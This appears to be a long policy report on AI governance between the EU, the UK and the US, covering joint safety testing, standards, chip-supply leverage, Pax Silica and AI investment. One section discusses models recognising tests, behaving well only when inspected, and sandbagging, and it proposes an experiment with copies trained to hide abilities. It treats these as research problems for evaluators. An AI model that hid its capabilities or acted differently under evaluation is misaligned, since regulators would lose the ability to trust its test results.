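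The number of attempts can matter even more. On the easier collection, the two models solved 49% and 57% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others. Suppose a model has a one in five chance of solving a task on each attempt. An institute that reports the average success rate would expect a score of 20%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success would expect about 89%. The second method may suit hacking tests better, because a criminal needs to get in only once, but the two scores cannot be compared directly.

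Ordinary mistakes also affected results. The instructions for one task were to open encrypt.txt, but the file was actually named encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A foreign regulator could not find such an error from the score alone and would need the records of what the agent did.

These exercises are fairly good evidence that institutes can share tests, as long as they fix the tasks, the scoring and the number of attempts, and share their code and records. They are weaker evidence about frontier models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models the network named were already public, and that it has published no further joint exercise since July 2025. The closest precedent for joint testing of frontier models is from late 2024, when the American and British institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI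 together before release.

Adan and colleagues also found that the institutes that led the joint exercises ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Canada translated, marked answers and helped with the analysis, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the three exercises. It may have preferred that role, but if it cannot run such tests, mutual recognition would mean accepting other countries' results with none to offer in return.

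### The American, British and European testers

The main government testers on the two sides of the Atlantic have different jobs. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center, part of his department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writes guidance on testing and evaluates models by agreement with their developers. The United States did not take part in the third joint exercise, but the exercise's hacking tests used the center's version of one of the task collections.

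The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' agreement, and neither it nor the American center can fine a developer. The institute led the hacking tests in the third exercise, maintains a widely used open-source testing program called Inspect, and has written a paper with the American center on how to analyse test records.

The EU's AI Office can act against developers through the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Mutual recognition of test results could make developers who are wary of the AI Office wary of British testers too. If a British test could lead directly to a recall in the EU, a developer might stop volunteering its models for British tests, and both sides would know less than before. The United Kingdom could reduce this risk by making tests compulsory,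 or the two sides could agree that the AI Office will repeat a test before it acts against a developer.

The American center poses a different problem because it answers to the department that restricted Anthropic's models in June. If a European institute told the center about a serious flaw in an American model, it would be informing the people who decide on export licences.

Secrecy limits all three. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, but would have evaluators withhold details such as test questions on biological weapons. Withholding them is sensible, since a published test can teach people how to do harm and can end up in a model's training data. But unless the institutes set up a secure way to exchange the full records, the AI Office might be least able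 to check evaluations of the most serious dangers.

### How formal standards are made

The network's guide is advice from one group of testers to others. Formal standards, which laws and contracts can refer to, take longer.

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, run a joint committee on AI. Its experts draft standards and revise them in response to comments. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating national members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. China, the United States and European countries all take part. The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. A company can be certified as following it and still release a dangerous model, because the standard covers the company's procedures and doesn't limit what a model can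 do.

European standards come from CEN and CENELEC, which bring together 34 national bodies. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act. A draft goes from expert working groups to a public enquiry and then normally to a formal vote. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the law only after the standard has been cited.

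The standards were due by August 2025, but in April of that year Euronews reported that they would slip to 2026. Smith, in a newsletter on AI standards, blames the complexity of the work, the need for agreement on an unusually large and varied committee, and a lack of existing material to draw on, since the EU had asked for standards in areas without settled good practice. He also points out that such delays are common. Revising the EU's cement standard, for example, has taken more than a decade.

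In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted emergency measures. They asked a small group of experts already working on the standards to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also let a standard skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well, leaving any remaining comments for the next version. A year later the Commission cited the first finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard came about 14 months after the original deadline, but more than a year before the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin.

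Developing standards quickly can reduce trust in them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, received a complaint about the openness of the process and the diversity of the experts involved. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies become more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency also matters to American companies, because they will have to show that they meet rules written largely by European national bodies.

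EN 18286 is meant for products such as software that ranks job applicants, so it will not help much with frontier models, whose developers use the EU's code of practice. The AI Office does not yet have a harmonised standard for measuring a model's hacking ability.

NIST's documents overlap with both the international and the European work. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and a table on NIST's website matches these to parts of ISO/IEC 42001. On testing, the network's guide builds on a NIST draft called AI 800-2, though their terms sometimes differ. For example, NIST uses "performance optimisation" and the guide uses "capability elicitation" for finding out what a model can do with suitable help. The guide also notes that the EU code requires tests to be valid and repeatable. An American developer that follows NIST's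 advice will therefore have done much of the work that European officials want to see, but it will not have gained any presumption under EU law, because a table that matches topics has no legal force.

### What happened to the 1998 agreement

The EU and the United States have tried mutual recognition before. An agreement they signed in May 1998 covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and the inspection of medicine factories. Each side kept its own rules, but an approved American laboratory could test a modem against the European rules, and European authorities would accept the certificate without requiring the manufacturer to test the modem again in Europe.

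The agreement worked best for telecommunications and interference. Laboratories could measure a device's radio emissions with calibrated instruments, and both sides trusted each other's process for approving laboratories. The part on electrical safety failed, although the measurements were no harder. The US agency responsible for workplace safety insisted on approving European laboratories itself, and the EU later suspended that part of the agreement. The part on medical devices never came fully into use.

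The part on medicines failed at first and succeeded much later. Each side had to establish that the other's factory inspectors were as good as its own, and they missed the three-year deadline. They revised the terms in 2017, and American regulators then assessed the EU's national inspectorates one by one, recognising the last in July 2019, 21 years after the signing. The United States and the EU now recognise each other's inspections but still decide separately which medicines to approve.

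For AI, the medicines agreement is the more useful precedent. The AI Office could assess the British institute's staff, security and methods, and agree to rely on certain kinds of test while still making its own decision about the AI model. An agreement like the one on modems would need something closer to a calibrated instrument, which AI testers do not have. AI testers also have less time, because a developer can replace a frontier model within months, whereas a factory may make the same medicine for decades. The test that suited the old model may be too easy for the new one.

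### Models that can recognise a test

An AI model may detect signs that it is being tested. A medicine cannot, though its factory's managers may clean up before an inspection. In the third joint exercise, testers asked an agent to create a fake identity and apply for a US social security number. The agent did so and added that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly and ethically", which suggests it had identified the task as a simulation. In English alone, Seah and colleagues found at least two such cases with one model and five with the other.

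Those numbers are small, and badly designed tools explain many of the cases. But testers can count only the models that mention being tested. According to the network's guide, a model may notice the test without saying so, and measuring this is still an open problem. It is also unclear which way this awareness skews the results. An agent that thinks a fraud is only an exercise may go ahead with it and look more dangerous than it is, while a model that behaves well only when it expects an inspection will look safer than it is.

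Having more governments run the test does not solve this problem. If institutes in London and Brussels use the same tasks, the same clues may allow a model to detect that it is being tested in both places, and both institutes will then reach the same wrong conclusion.

The network has also not yet agreed on how to run the tests that regulators would most want to rely on. Its guide covers automatically scored tests, mainly of what models know and can do. It does not cover attempts to bypass safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, or how to interpret the results. The guide applies only partly to agents, which the network plans to address next.

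Present tests are therefore not reliable enough for one government to accept another's finding that a frontier model is safe, but they may well be reliable enough for it to accept a warning that a model is dangerous. If a model breaks into a practice network in London, and the records show that it did not find the answers online, it can do the same in Brussels. A failure to break in is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because the cause might be a poor prompt, a misnamed file or deliberate underperformance by the model. If governments accepted only each other's warnings, officials would learn of dangers sooner. Developers would gain little from this and may not push for it, because they mostly want a finding of safety in one country to count in the others.

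### What results would settle it

A useful experiment would have several institutes test the same unreleased models independently, following the same written procedure. They would record their settings in advance and compare results only after all had finished. If they put nearly every model on the same side of the danger limit, including models close to it, governments could rely on one another's measurements. The pilot did not show that institutes can agree independently, because the teams agreed on the maths scores only after debugging their code together.

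A harder experiment would test whether the institutes can detect models that hide their abilities. A developer could train some copies of a model to hide a known ability whenever they seemed to be in a test, and mix them with ordinary copies. The institutes would then try to identify the altered copies. If they often missed them, no government should accept a foreign institute's finding that a model is safe. A good result would be convincing only in a large trial, because an institute that caught all 20 altered copies might still, at the usual 95% confidence level, have a true miss rate as high as one in seven. Copies trained to hide an ability may also be easier to catch than a model that learned to do so by itself.

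Governments could also check test results against the incident reports that developers send to the AI Office and the American states. If models that did well on the tests caused clearly fewer incidents than others with similar numbers of users, that would be evidence that the tests measure real risk. Collecting this evidence would take several years because serious incidents are rare, and the institutes would have to keep their old results in a comparable form.

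## Chips: whether mutual dependence protects allies

The US Commerce Department can still stop a French hospital from using an American model, no matter how well governments share their test results. Some analysts think the chip supply chain could protect allies better. American developers need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory to keep improving their models, so Washington might hesitate to cut off the countries that supply them.

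In his December 2025 essay *Forging a Pax Silica*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, proposes rebuilding Western alliances on this dependence. He thinks shared values have not kept the alliances steady through changes of government, and would rather rely on "hard leverage and mutual dependency". An ally would supply something the United States needs and get close access to American technology in return. The ally would receive fewer unconditional promises than before, but a new American president would have a selfish reason to keep the promises it did receive.

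Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at the University of Cambridge, answers that the United States can withdraw models and services immediately and that allies cannot stockpile them. If so, an ally could go without American AI for a year before its own countermeasures hurt the United States.

### How quickly each side could do harm

The June shutdown shows how quickly access to a model can be cut off. According to *Who pulls the plug* (2026), an account by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the order to Anthropic came at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and applied immediately. It was 11:21 p.m. in Paris, so a French company that relied on Fable 5 had no working day to prepare. The other times in this table are rough estimates based on how customers use each product.

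| Supply | Who could cut it off | What happens first | When serious harm begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | United States | Requests fail | Within hours |
| Cloud computing | United States | Software and data go offline | Hours to days |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mainly South Korea | Chip production slows as stocks run out | Weeks to months |
| AI chips | United States | Existing chips keep working | A year or more |
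| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Chip factories keep running but cannot expand | A year or more, or sooner without spare parts |

An embargo on chips or lithography machines takes effect slowly because the customer already owns a stock of them. Suppose a European country has 100,000 AI chips, loses 5% of them a year to faults and plans to buy 50,000 more this year. After a year's embargo it would have 95,000 chips instead of 145,000. It would have about a third fewer than planned, but could still run nearly everything it ran before.

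A Dutch embargo on new machines would be just as slow to take effect. If a factory in Taiwan had 100 extreme-ultraviolet machines and had planned to add 20 that year, it would still have 100 at the end of it. Nvidia would get fewer chips than it wanted, but American developers would keep the chips they already had. The Dutch could make the embargo work faster by withholding spare parts and engineers, but that would hurt a Taiwanese company first, and European buyers of AI chips would suffer along with American ones.

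ASML would also have trouble carrying out such a threat, because it makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego. Washington could answer a Dutch embargo by cutting off the light sources, and then neither country could complete a machine.

Of the supplies the allies could withhold, memory would have the fastest effect, because every new AI chip needs it. But it comes mainly from South Korea, which is outside the G7. Withholding Japan's photoresists would also have a faster effect than withholding chipmaking machines, because factories use up photoresists continuously.

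Japan has tried something similar against a friendly country. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, including some photoresists. South Korea depended heavily on Japan for these chemicals, but its factories kept running while their owners looked for other suppliers, and Japan did not win a quick concession. It removed the restrictions in 2023, after a new South Korean president had proposed a settlement.

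### Whether a slow threat can deter

The harm from losing a supply also depends on how long it takes to find a substitute, which favors allies. A hospital with a fallback ready can replace a lost model within a day, at least for ordinary work, but nobody can replace ASML that quickly. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) report estimates that China is probably 5 to 10 years from making its own extreme-ultraviolet machines or chip-design software, even though it has been trying hard. The United States might build such machines faster than that, but it would probably need ASML's help.

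Losing access to American cloud computing would be the worst case for Europe, because a cut-off would work immediately and customers would need months to move. A hospital can send its patients' records to a different model only if it can still reach the records. However, American cloud companies would also immediately lose a lot of European revenue, which makes a general cut-off much less likely than an order blocking access to one or two models.

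Ó hÉigeartaigh is therefore right about speed, but Leicht's argument still partly holds, because a slow threat can deter someone who is planning years ahead. An American official who wanted to exclude Europe from frontier AI permanently would have to consider what the Netherlands might do to chip production over the same period, while an official rushing to deal with a security flaw would not. Mutual dependence should protect allies better against a long, deliberate exclusion than against another order like the one in June.

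The protection may also weaken over time. Leicht points out that the United States wants to make at home the same things it wants from its allies, so an ally might hesitate to build more factories for a customer that plans to leave. If ASML helped the Americans manufacture its machines, the Netherlands might be "signing away their advantage".

American developers would also lose users if allies stopped trusting them. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, expects calls for AI sovereignty to push much of the world towards Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). This could happen without any threat from allied governments. But the losses would build up slowly, as would the effects of a lithography embargo.

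### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht's proposal is more specific and would put pressure on Washington sooner. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described "compute-for-access" deals. An ally would offer an American developer about a gigawatt of data centre capacity, ready within one or two years. In return, the developer would promise in writing to sell its models in that country on the same terms as in the United States. Leicht expects the developer to then lobby against restrictions on foreign customers. AI Frontiers makes the same argument for hosting American companies' computers in Europe. Nvidia would also have contracts at stake.

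He would rather make these deals with companies because American officials tend to bring other disputes into agreements between governments. His example is the 2025 technology deal between the United States and the United Kingdom, which the Americans had stalled by that December while they sought concessions on other matters, including food safety standards. But companies can also back out, as OpenAI did from part of its British data centre plans, citing copyright law and energy prices.

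The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that a developer would be powerless if the government acted on security grounds. He cited a Wired report that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company, had helped prompt the June order. Leicht called the shutdown a "red herring", because Americans had lost Fable 5 too. He argued that if a model is safe enough for every company in the United States, the security case for keeping it from allies cannot be very strong.

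That reasoning is sensible, but Lutnick did not follow it, since his letter barred only foreigners. A developer with better identity checks and a contract to exchange access for compute would have had to break that contract on 12 June.

The contract might still have helped in the negotiations afterwards, though Leicht accepts that it would do less to secure access to the most restricted models. He thinks allied companies seeking access like that in Project Glasswing would also have to meet American security standards, including checks on their ties to China.

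Allies that trained their own frontier model to escape the problem would still face it. Leicht guesses that they would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and American coding agents to work quickly. He also argues that the United States would risk less by refusing to sell chips to Europe than by refusing to sell them to China. China would put more effort into making its own, which is one argument for selling to it, whereas Europe would have no chips.

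Leicht thinks allies could bargain for chips together, using ASML's machines, South Korean memory and Japanese equipment as leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* similarly finds that Europe, Japan and South Korea collectively have enough technology, capital and market power to keep some freedom of action. But Leicht doubts that the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea would join at first, because each still hopes to benefit from its own relationship with Washington.

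### Pax Silica

The Trump administration has its own plan for organising this dependence. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state, launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with six partners. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve 'Pax Silica' Through AI* lists them as Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Helberg described it as an "economic security coalition", according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*.

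Pax Silica's members mostly qualify by having something useful to offer. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* lists Australia's minerals, Japanese and South Korean chipmaking, India's engineers, Sweden's 5G equipment, and the energy and money of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign, despite repeated American requests. Taiwan also took part without signing.

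In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, barely more than a page long, the signatories plan to work together on minerals, energy, chips, data centres and frontier models. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and cooperate on enforcing their own policies to protect sensitive technology. They will also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology.

The British and Japanese governments signed the declaration containing that sentence in December, but Lutnick's letter in June did not exempt their companies. The declaration contained only a promise to try.

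*Pax Silica*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, interprets the group of the same name as dividing countries into allies, which help build American AI, and clients, which only buy it. Allies would get priority in a crisis. But under the June order, Commerce treated a founding member of the group no better than a country outside it. The paper's distinction may fit chips better, because officials have to decide who gets a limited supply and can rank the buyers, whereas an order to switch off a model doesn't require a ranking.

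### Why the EU signed, and on what conditions

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026. It said more resilient chip supply chains would help European business and contribute to technological sovereignty (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined the same week, and Helberg put the membership at 24.

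The national governments had agreed only after receiving assurances from the Commission. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* describes the statement that the Commission sent them:

- The declaration is not legally binding and does not limit the EU's freedom to regulate.
- National governments keep their powers over export controls and the screening of foreign investment.
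- The Commission will report to the governments regularly, seek their guidance and protect EU unity.
- Pax Silica will not replace the G7's work on raw materials, digital policy and economic security.
- The EU takes part on the understanding that an earlier joint statement guarantees its access to advanced chips.

France had pressed for several of these points, including a clear role for national governments and an explanation of how Pax Silica fitted with the G7. Some governments feared that Washington would try to divide them. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-owned Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France also called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe".

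France's worry about division was reasonable, because Washington had sought Dutch membership separately for months. Once the EU joined as a whole, the Dutch at least had the support of an agreed European position. But the Commission set out the conditions in a document to its own member states, including France. They reflect what the Commission believes it signed and do not bind the United States.

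American officials may attach political duties to signing the declaration, which Brussels regards as a statement of intent. In an August draft letter telling partners to choose between Washington and Beijing, the State Department called signing "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", according to Outlook Business' *China or US*. Kazakhstan had caused particular difficulty by joining both Pax Silica and China's AI organisation.

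The European Parliament did not debate any of this beforehand, which Marco Perugini objects to in Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026). Under Article 218 of the EU's main treaty, the Parliament must consent to a binding international agreement on a subject where it shares the power to legislate. It shares that power over chip policy and helped pass the European Chips Act. But the declaration is not binding, so governments could leave the Parliament out, and Perugini accepts that they followed the correct procedure.

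Perugini argues that leaving Pax Silica could still become difficult. The group has a proposed fund and a training programme designed with Stanford, and chip suppliers might start to see countries outside it as less reliable. He wants the Commission to assess these features and consider giving the Parliament a debate. A debate would have taken little time, and members could have asked what a promise to "endeavor" was worth while Fable 5 was switched off. But if the Parliament had to approve every non-binding text, it would have less time for binding laws. Perugini's case will become stronger if European governments put substantial money into the group.

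### The $40 billion chip clause

The Commission relied on an earlier text, the EU-US joint statement of 21 August 2025, which set out a broader trade deal. In that statement, the EU says it intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also plans to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States "will endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements are in place.

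The United States has not guaranteed the EU a supply of chips. It names no quantity or delivery date, and the EU has no remedy if the chips do not arrive. Its side of the arrangement also depends on European security rules that Washington could judge inadequate. The Commission seems to have known that access was not guaranteed, because it told the member states that it would ask the United States to confirm access "without any export restrictions".

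The European side of the clause is loose too. The EU does not buy most of the chips in Europe, so it cannot promise what private data centre companies will order. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, $40 billion would pay for about a million of them, a third of what Leicht thinks an allied frontier model would need.

Qatar's agreement of November 2026 is firmer than the joint statement between the EU and the United States. It sets a number of chips and a period, whereas the statement says only that the EU intends to buy and the United States intends to help. The statement still has some value, since officials who wanted to restrict sales to Europe would have to explain why they were turning away a $40 billion customer. But it covers only chips and offers no protection against another order on models.

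### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members of Pax Silica endorsed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only three are in the G7, and none is in the EU.

The signatories went well beyond chips. They intend to protect sensitive technologies, including the components and knowledge needed to make them, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and communications networks, as Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports. They also promised to coordinate against economic coercion and supply disruptions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) lists the subjects of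 five planned working groups:

1. Innovation policy
2. Adoption of advanced AI
3. Supply-chain cooperation
4. Secure industrial hubs
5. Technology security and resilience

The fifth group would be the natural place to discuss warnings before one member restricts another's access to a model, but the accounts of the declaration do not mention any duty to give them. The text is aimed at China without naming it. Read literally, it could also apply to the United States, which caused the largest sudden disruption to Britain's AI supply in 2026.

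Before the meeting, European governments objected to vague definitions, the American use of "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews. The dispute over terminology is partly legal. The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and does not mention superintelligence, so a European government could not easily say which products a promise about superintelligence covered.

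The vague definitions could have practical consequences. The Chinese company COSCO owns most of the company that runs the Greek port of Piraeus. If Greece promised to protect ports from hostile influence, Washington might later argue that COSCO's ownership broke the promise, even though Greece had joined Pax Silica to secure its supply of AI technology. The text is non-binding, so Greece would not have to act, but refusing would be harder.

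The absence of EU signatures might have been temporary. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission expected to sign within days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). There appears to have been no announcement by early December that they had signed.

According to the same Chinese account, the declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system of export restrictions against China. The members could therefore agree on the goal and still differ in what they sell to China. Trump was due to discuss AI and technology trade with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen later that week.

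### How far allied chip controls align

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan, the three main makers of chipmaking equipment, already restrict much of what they sell to China. The United States imposed controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them in October 2022. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September 2023 and extended the requirement to more immersion machines a year later. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to send China an extreme-ultraviolet machine, which uses newer technology than immersion machines.

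These talks are one of the few real tests of how much power a monopoly gives a smaller ally. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, by the newsletter Features and Targets, defines leverage as the ability to change or limit a leading power's decisions, and argues that nobody has tested empirically how much of it such positions provide. ASML's position gave the Dutch government a separate decision to make, which took it almost a year longer than Washington. But the Dutch ended up much closer to the American position than to their own starting point. They also never threatened to withhold machines from American customers, so the case is evidence of how well a monopoly helps an ally resist pressure, but offers little evidence of how well it would work as a threat.

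The controls still differ in places. The American rules of 2022 barred US citizens from helping China's advanced chip factories without a licence. The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 placed no such general limit on Dutch or Japanese citizens, so a Dutch engineer could do some work in China that an American could not. The United States can close some of these gaps by extending its rules to foreign-made equipment, but doing so tends to anger the governments whose help it wants.

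The US decides largely alone on AI chip exports because the Netherlands and Japan do not make products that compete with Nvidia's, and US decisions have changed often. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) calls the administration's use of export controls "somewhat erratic". In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China while the Dutch were still blocking sales of ASML's best machines there. The Elcano Royal Institute explains the H200 decision as a deliberate attempt to keep China one chip generation behind while Nvidia's Chinese revenue funds the next generation. Even if that is the plan, it lets Nvidia sell more to China while ASML still gives up sales there.

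Enforcement is another weakness. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the controls as leaky because of smuggling. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act that would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. These checks would help to catch smugglers in Malaysia, but they would also apply to chips in Germany. A location check cannot switch off a chip, but buyers there would want to know what information the hardware sends to its manufacturer and whether American officials could see it.

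### The November rule and Chinese developers

Chinese developers could also legally get around the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a US licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. This is a more conventional use of export law than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, because a chip is plainly an item shipped from one country to another.

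The rule reduces Washington's need for a common policy with its allies. A Japanese cloud company that used Nvidia chips to serve a large Chinese customer would apparently need an American licence, even if Japan had no objection to the customer. The Japanese government would neither make nor enforce that decision. Allied governments could still help with enforcement, since they can inspect data centres on their own territory more easily than American officials can.

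It is too early to measure the effects after less than three weeks, but there is some evidence of what Chinese developers expect. In November, The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, the Chinese company which makes the open-weight Kimi models, thinks the time between its major releases would double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. The forecast supports the American belief that rented chips matter, but it assumes a complete loss of access, and existing data centres may go on serving Moonshot for some time. The company could also still use Chinese chips.

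The delay would also affect Europe, because a European fallback might run on a Chinese open-weight model. If Moonshot released a major model every six months, a ministry that always stored the newest one would have a model three months old on average. If Moonshot released one a year, the average age would be six months. Tighter controls on China would therefore make European governments somewhat more dependent on American models, unless Mistral or another allied developer could fill the gap.

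## Joint investment and adoption: who pays and who gains

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic have announced very large investments in AI and related industries since 2025, though much of the money may never arrive. Some of it could make allies less dependent on American models and cloud services, but some would pay for more American services in Europe.

An announced sum may be only a non-binding promise. It becomes a commitment when a budget or contract obliges someone to pay, and spending when the money is paid. If a company announces a £1 billion data centre, signs a £300 million contract for chips and pays a £50 million deposit, a newspaper could accurately report any of the three figures, but the company has spent only £50 million.

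| Programme | Announced | Who would pay | Who would own the result | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-US joint statement | $600 billion | European companies | Those companies | Promise |
| InvestAI | €200 billion | Mostly private investors | Mostly those investors | Mostly promise |
| AI gigafactories (part of InvestAI) | Over €30 billion | One-third public, two-thirds private | The winning consortia | About €1 billion of EU money committed, no winners |
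| Pledges alongside the US-UK deal | £31 billion | Mainly American technology companies | Those companies | Some projects paused or dropped |
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million | US government, with outside investors | Not settled | No confirmed spending |
| Panama cargo project | Up to $50 million | US government | Not settled | No confirmed award |

### The promises to Washington and London

The largest figure comes from the joint statement of August 2025, in which the EU and the United States expect European companies to invest an additional $600 billion in strategic American sectors through 2028. This is separate from the $40 billion of chip purchases. The Commission cannot order companies to invest, and the statement names none. It also sets no baseline for judging which investment is additional. EU companies already employ 5.3 million Americans, according to the German Marshall Fund's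 *A Transatlantic Economic Reset*, and many would have expanded in the United States without a trade deal.

The British agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, was supposed to bring money the other way. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others announced a combined £31 billion for the United Kingdom, mostly for AI infrastructure. The two governments, however, commit no funds and accept no legal obligations in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*. The deal takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, so Washington can hold up joint AI research over a trade dispute. It suspended the deal within three months over food standards and digital regulation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025).

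Talks restarted in February 2026, but the two sides still disagree about online safety rules and Britain's 2% tax on the revenue of large digital companies. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, reports that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, is willing to discuss the tax. She asks whether Britain will give up regulatory powers for a deal of uncertain benefit. That would be a poor trade if Britain got only the companies' pledges in return, because the US government cannot enforce them.

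OpenAI paused its British data centre project, Stargate UK, in April, two months after the talks restarted. It said it would go ahead when conditions such as "regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI was also cutting back its spending plans before a public listing. The timing suggests that better relations between the two governments were not enough to make the project worthwhile.

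### The AI gigafactories

Von der Leyen launched InvestAI in February 2025 with a target of €200 billion, of which companies and investors had pledged about €150 billion. The clearest part of the plan is for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running advanced models.

The Commission opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, the seven would have at least 600,000 chips, a fifth of what Leicht thinks allies would need to train their own frontier model.

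The EU and national governments are supposed to provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion. The public share is not a construction grant. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A consortium pays for the site and the chips.
2. Before construction, the EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. National governments promise at least as much.
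3. The governments pay when the site is running, and get a guaranteed share of its capacity.
4. The consortium sells the rest to other customers.

If the equipment cost €2.5 billion, for example, the EU would promise up to €425 million and national governments would promise at least as much. Together they would cover about a third of the cost, and the consortium would have to recover the rest from the market. This protects taxpayers if a consortium never finishes its data centre, but leaves private investors with most of the risk.

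The EU has committed only about €1 billion to AI gigafactories so far. Another €4 billion depends on the next EU budget, which governments are still negotiating. The EU's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC JU, confirms in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) that most of the public money will come from that budget. By contrast, the EU and participating countries have committed over €2.6 billion to a network of smaller computing centres called AI factories, according to EU Reporter.

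Nobody had bid by 22 October, when the Commission moved the original deadline of 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders often wait until the last few days. The later delays are more informative. The organisers moved one group of bids to 4 February 2027 so that national governments could complete their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Some governments had therefore not yet committed their half of the public money.

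The other group, which includes a Spanish bid backed by Telefónica and Banco Santander, now has until 30 December. The Commission still plans to choose winners in early 2027 and start construction that year, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

The sites might not serve mainly European customers. Open Future points out that the tender lets large American cloud companies act as anchor customers, and that the services they sell from the site may be exempt from the tender's sovereignty conditions. The Commission apparently doubts that European demand will be enough at first, so bidders that rely on a few large customers must explain how they will find more European ones over time.

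### The Pax Silica Fund and the Panama project

In March 2026 the US State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. This is less than a third of what Mistral borrowed for one data centre near Paris. The department hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. It said it would work with Congress on the money, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that Congress had appropriated any of it or that the department had spent any.

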